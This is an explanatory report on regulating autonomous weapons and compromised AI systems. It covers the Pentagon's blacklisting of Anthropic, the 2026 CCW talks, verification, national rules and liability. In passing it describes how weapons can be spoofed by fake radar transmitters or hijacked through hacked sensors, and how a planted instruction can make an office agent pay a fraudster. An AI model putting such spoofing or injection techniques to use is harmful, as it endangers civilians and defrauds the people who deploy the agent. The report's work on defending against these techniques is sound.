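Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also reports Hegseth's argument that the company's restrictions could compromise military operations. He and President Trump have accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing, which the company denies.

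The courts have split over the designation. Hegseth had used two laws, and in August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of them, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The judge also blocked a government-wide ban on the company and an order forbidding military contractors to do any business with it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

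On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had apparently not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain unless the court rehears the case and rules differently.

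A supplier's refusal has the same weakness as General Xu's, because the government can turn to somebody else. Refusal is also expensive. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which may deter its competitors from refusing. Such rules are therefore likely to hold only if several leading suppliers adopt them, or if one has a product that the government can't replace.

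Anthropic's two limits also have different justifications. The objection that autonomous weapons are unreliable will weaken as they improve, but a more reliable weapon is also more useful to a ruler who wants orders carried out without question. Anyone worried that these weapons won't refuse orders, as soldiers might, needs a reason for limits that applies even to weapons that work perfectly.

The department's concern deserves weight even from people who fear misuse by governments. A company that can disable an army's software has a power over the state that no voter gave it, and a company with a hidden loyalty in its models would have a worse form of that power. Delivering a fixed version that the supplier can't switch off would remove much of that danger, but the supplier would then struggle to detect or stop a prohibited use. If a legislature set the limits on use, neither the company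 nor the defence secretary would be choosing them alone.

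## Judging what laws and international agreements add

A legislature can bind only its own government. Governments have tried to agree on common rules mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states and five protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

### From the 2019 principles to the 2026 report

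In November 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) endorsed eleven guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which are annexed to the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2019). Under principle (f), states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security and other safeguards, "including cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing". They should also consider how likely the weapons are to spread or be acquired by terrorists.

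This duty is weak because a state can consider a risk and then accept it. The wording also leaves out behavioural manipulation, so a weapon with perfect cyber-security could meet the requirement and still attack a cheap transmitter that an enemy has put beside a hospital.

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) later drafted much more specific measures for limiting damage in its *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025. Under this draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that nobody can recall would meet the last requirement if it had a self-destruct timer.

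The draft does not mention hacking or terrorists. It comes closest in a paragraph on states refraining from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. That would do little about theft, because it doesn't cover weapons that an army can use lawfully, and these are just as useful to a group that steals them.

In September 2026 the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, removed the paragraph on manufacturing. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties states already had. Armenia regretted that the revised draft didn't address transfers or the risk of diversion, in which weapons reach someone other than the intended recipient.

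The group adopted its final report on 4 September. In den Bosch summarised it at a later meeting, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The summary mentioned "a broad range of risk mitigation measures" but not hacking, spoofing or terrorists. Those measures could include security, but it seems to be less prominent than it was in 2019.

The final report also dropped the December draft's requirement that an autonomous weapon's parts be "functionally integrated". It defines the weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without an operator intervening. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari points out that in a military network the sensor that finds a target may differ from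 one attack to the next, so it is not always possible to say in advance which equipment belongs to the weapon. That uncertainty is awkward for lawyers, but a definition that can include distant sensors suits security reviewers, because an enemy who hacks one can redirect the weapon without touching it.

The new definition probably covers the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained that a weapon still counts if people specify a class of targets and the system chooses among them, but not if the attack's planners have picked out a specific group themselves, such as one particular formation. Russia could argue that its operators had picked the gas station, but the software reportedly chose which object there to hit.

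### The November 2026 conference

The members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a legally binding protocol. Peru's ambassador proposed a compromise timetable with 15 days of negotiation a year in 2027 and 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), had judged the experts' report a sufficient basis for negotiations, even though it didn't reflect all the progress the experts had made.

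Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, published its count of supportive states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Either way, they were a large majority, but decisions required consensus.

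The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November. The experts now have a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. The members will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the wording changed over the last night. Løvold favours a treaty, but the account is detailed. The proposed "protocol" first became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three. The United States had also worked to weaken the text and, according to Jurist, preferred voluntary norms.

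The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a significant step forward. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quotes him as saying that the next stage should establish which weapons international law can forbid and which it can regulate. The experts can still discuss that, but they no longer have an explicit instruction to write prohibitions. An army choosing a weapon now should therefore expect no new CCW treaty before 2028 at the earliest, and possibly none at all.

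### Prohibition, limits or existing law

Supporters of a ban object mainly to machines deciding whom to kill, though those who signed the 2015 letter worry more about an arms race. Stop Killer Robots is especially concerned about weapons that target people, and argues that delay endangers civilians because armies are already using the technology.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports the experts' prohibition on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they wouldn't risk attacking civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and terrorists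 would get hold of these weapons.

Under the ICRC's proposal, the remaining autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. These remain military targets, whereas a bus that an army has borrowed to move troops may be carrying civilians again when the weapon arrives. The limit would prevent many accidental attacks on civilians, but someone could still draw a weapon restricted to radars towards a hospital by placing a transmitter beside it that imitates a radar.

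Russia says existing humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict, already covers these weapons fully. It sees no convincing case for further restrictions, thinks the weapons could reduce harm, and wants each state to choose its own methods of human control. Türkiye also opposes a binding instrument. China supports developing rules within the CCW but wants a mandate that every member can accept.

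Existing law forbids attacks that fail to distinguish civilians from soldiers. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to review whether a new weapon is lawful, though neither the United States nor Türkiye has joined that protocol. According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary, states should judge the weapon by its normal use and don't have to foresee every misuse. So a state could approve a weapon that is lawful in normal use but easy to hijack. Austria says that without common rules, states will interpret the law in many ways.

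### Whether inspectors could check the software

Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it chooses its own targets. A software update can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one, and another can turn it back before an inspection.

Suppose a state declares 1,000 drones, and 50 of them contain forbidden software. Inspectors who examine 50 drones at random have about a 93% chance of finding at least one violation. But they will find nothing if the state replaces the software before they arrive, and they won't examine any drones the state has hidden.

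Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a different method in a 2013 paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. A state would record the evidence of human control for each attack, calculate a short digital fingerprint of the record, and give only the fingerprint to a treaty organisation. If somebody later alleged a violation, the state would show the record to inspectors, who would recalculate the fingerprint. A mismatch would reveal that someone had altered the record. The method protects military secrets, but it can't prove that the original record was accurate or that the state recorded every attack.

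Inspecting the code itself would meet more resistance. Türkiye stated for the record that nobody should read the experts' report as requiring states to share source code or training data. Commercial secrecy is one reason for such a position, but there is also a good security reason, because an enemy with the code can search it for ways to deceive the weapon.

Physical limits are much easier to check. An inspector can measure a battery and count the missiles a drone can carry, so the treaty could cap flight time and the number of shots. A ban on targeting people is harder to check because the same camera and computer can recognise either people or tanks. The ICRC's combination therefore includes some rules that inspectors could check and a ban that is as hard to verify as a wider prohibition. Existing law gives inspectors little to check before an attack, and CCW members report on their own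 compliance.

An unverifiable rule can still have some effect, because captured weapons and defectors provide evidence. Ukrainian experts found the targeting code in Zaporizhzhia without Russia's permission. But they found it in drones that Russia had already used, so the evidence came too late to save the people those drones killed.

### Whether a treaty would reach terrorists and repressive governments

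Terrorist groups won't sign a treaty, and making their attacks illegal adds little when murder is already a crime. But a treaty could affect their suppliers. If armies stopped making drones that hunt people, terrorist groups would have none to steal, and governments would find it harder to justify giving them to armed groups they support. This is a strong reason for the ICRC's proposed ban, though the ban would do less about the commercial drones that most groups adapt.

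The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines is a useful comparison. Legal trade in these mines almost stopped, even though several major powers never joined. Armed groups kept making their own from explosives and household parts. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia, so even governments that normally respect such agreements may abandon them when they feel threatened.

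Determined regimes can also break a treaty while remaining members. Syria joined the ban on chemical weapons in 2013, and international investigators later found that its forces had used sarin and chlorine after that. That treaty has inspectors and controls on chemicals, while the CCW has no inspectors or controls for software.

A protocol under the CCW would have another gap, because the convention applies to armed conflict and expressly excludes riots and similar unrest. A government that turned armed drones on demonstrators would violate human rights law but, in most cases, not the protocol. A complete ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, including their development, would leave governments with fewer of them to use against demonstrators, whereas a rule that only limited how armies use them in war would not.

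Governments that refuse a ban might still agree to keep these weapons from terrorists. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Russia and the United States both voted for it, and neither had to give up any weapons. A similar resolution could require states to secure their stocks of autonomous weapons and criminalise trafficking in them. It would be harder to enforce than controls on uranium, because drone parts are ordinary goods, but it would avoid the dispute that stalled the talks in Geneva.

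### Whether rivals could share safeguards

An army benefits from making its weapons hard to hijack even if its rivals do nothing. It benefits further if they do the same, because a terrorist group that hijacked either side's weapon could start a war that neither side wanted. But a state that gives up autonomous weapons may be worse off if its rival secretly keeps them, so verification matters far more to a prohibition than to common security standards.

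Rivals can share security methods without revealing their secrets. A well-designed system for authenticating commands stays secure even if everybody knows how it works, as long as the keys remain secret. Governments could likewise publish tests for resistance to spoofing without publishing their own results.

However, each side in a war wants to hack the other's weapons, so neither will help to close every weakness. Intelligence agencies may also keep quiet about a flaw they hope to use. Cooperation is more plausible on preventing accidents in peacetime. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for encounters between their warships, including a ban on simulating attacks by aiming guns at each other. Each crew could see whether the other complied. Crews could also see whether autonomous patrol boats followed a rule to stay a fixed distance from foreign ships, since the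 rule would concern what the boat does and not its software.

Some promises may be worth making even if nobody can check them. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country could inspect the other's systems, but each had a strong reason to keep the promise, since a machine that launched by mistake would also endanger the country that owned it.

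### National and civilian rules

The main American policy is the January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that leaves much room for interpretation. The weapon must work as expected against enemies who adapt. It must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or ask for further instructions.

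The directive's definition of failure includes cyber attacks, spoofing, decoys and interference with suppliers, so it covers more than the CCW principle of 2019. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The department can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress, because it is policy and not a statute.

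Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and to resist attacks, including tampered training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. A buyer should therefore ask the supplier which date applies to its product.

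Many of the systems discussed here fall outside Article 15. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes and leaves cars and many drones mostly to separate safety rules. An office agent that pays bills usually doesn't count as high-risk.

Cars have stricter rules. Under UN Regulation 155, a manufacturer must show that it manages a vehicle's cyber risks from the design stage until after sale, including risks from suppliers and false satellite-navigation messages. The EU has applied the regulation to all new cars since July 2024. A companion, Regulation 156, covers software updates. A Jeep with the weaknesses found in 2015 would have trouble getting approval under these rules. The United States doesn't use them; manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and the regulator can order a recall when it finds a safety defect.

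### Who answers for harm done by a compromised system

The attacker is responsible, but victims may never find the attacker, and a foreign government is unlikely to hand one over. Laws therefore also need to set out what the owner and manufacturer owe. The 2019 principles and the December 2025 draft both state that accountability cannot pass to machines, and civilian law is similar. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own false statements, and ordered the airline to compensate a customer.

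| What happened | Who may have to answer, besides the attacker |
|---|---|
| A hacker uses a flaw after the owner ignored the repair | The owner, for negligence |
| A hacker uses a flaw that made the product unsafe when it was sold | The manufacturer |
| An enemy spoofs an army's weapon, which kills civilians | The army's state, if it neglected feasible precautions |
| A government orders its own weapons to attack civilians | The state, and those who gave or knowingly carried out the order |

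Criminal responsibility is the hardest to establish. A prosecutor normally has to prove that a commander intended a war crime or knew it would happen, and a commander whose weapon was spoofed may have done neither. If the enemy who sent the false signals remains unknown, a court may convict nobody, even though the deaths were preventable. Clear legal duties might close this gap, which better software doesn't do. If the law required a commander to confirm a target's position from two independent sources, investigators could at least establish whether the commander had done so, provided the logs survived.

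Civil claims are easier because a victim doesn't have to prove a crime. A new EU directive on product liability applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Weak cyber-security can count as a defect, and a hacker's involvement doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. So a manufacturer might have to compensate someone injured by one of its delivery drones after it was hacked.

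The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. If a planted instruction makes an office agent pay a fraudster, the company has to rely on its contract with the supplier, its insurance or its bank's rules on refunds. The company should settle who bears that loss before giving the agent access to its bank account.
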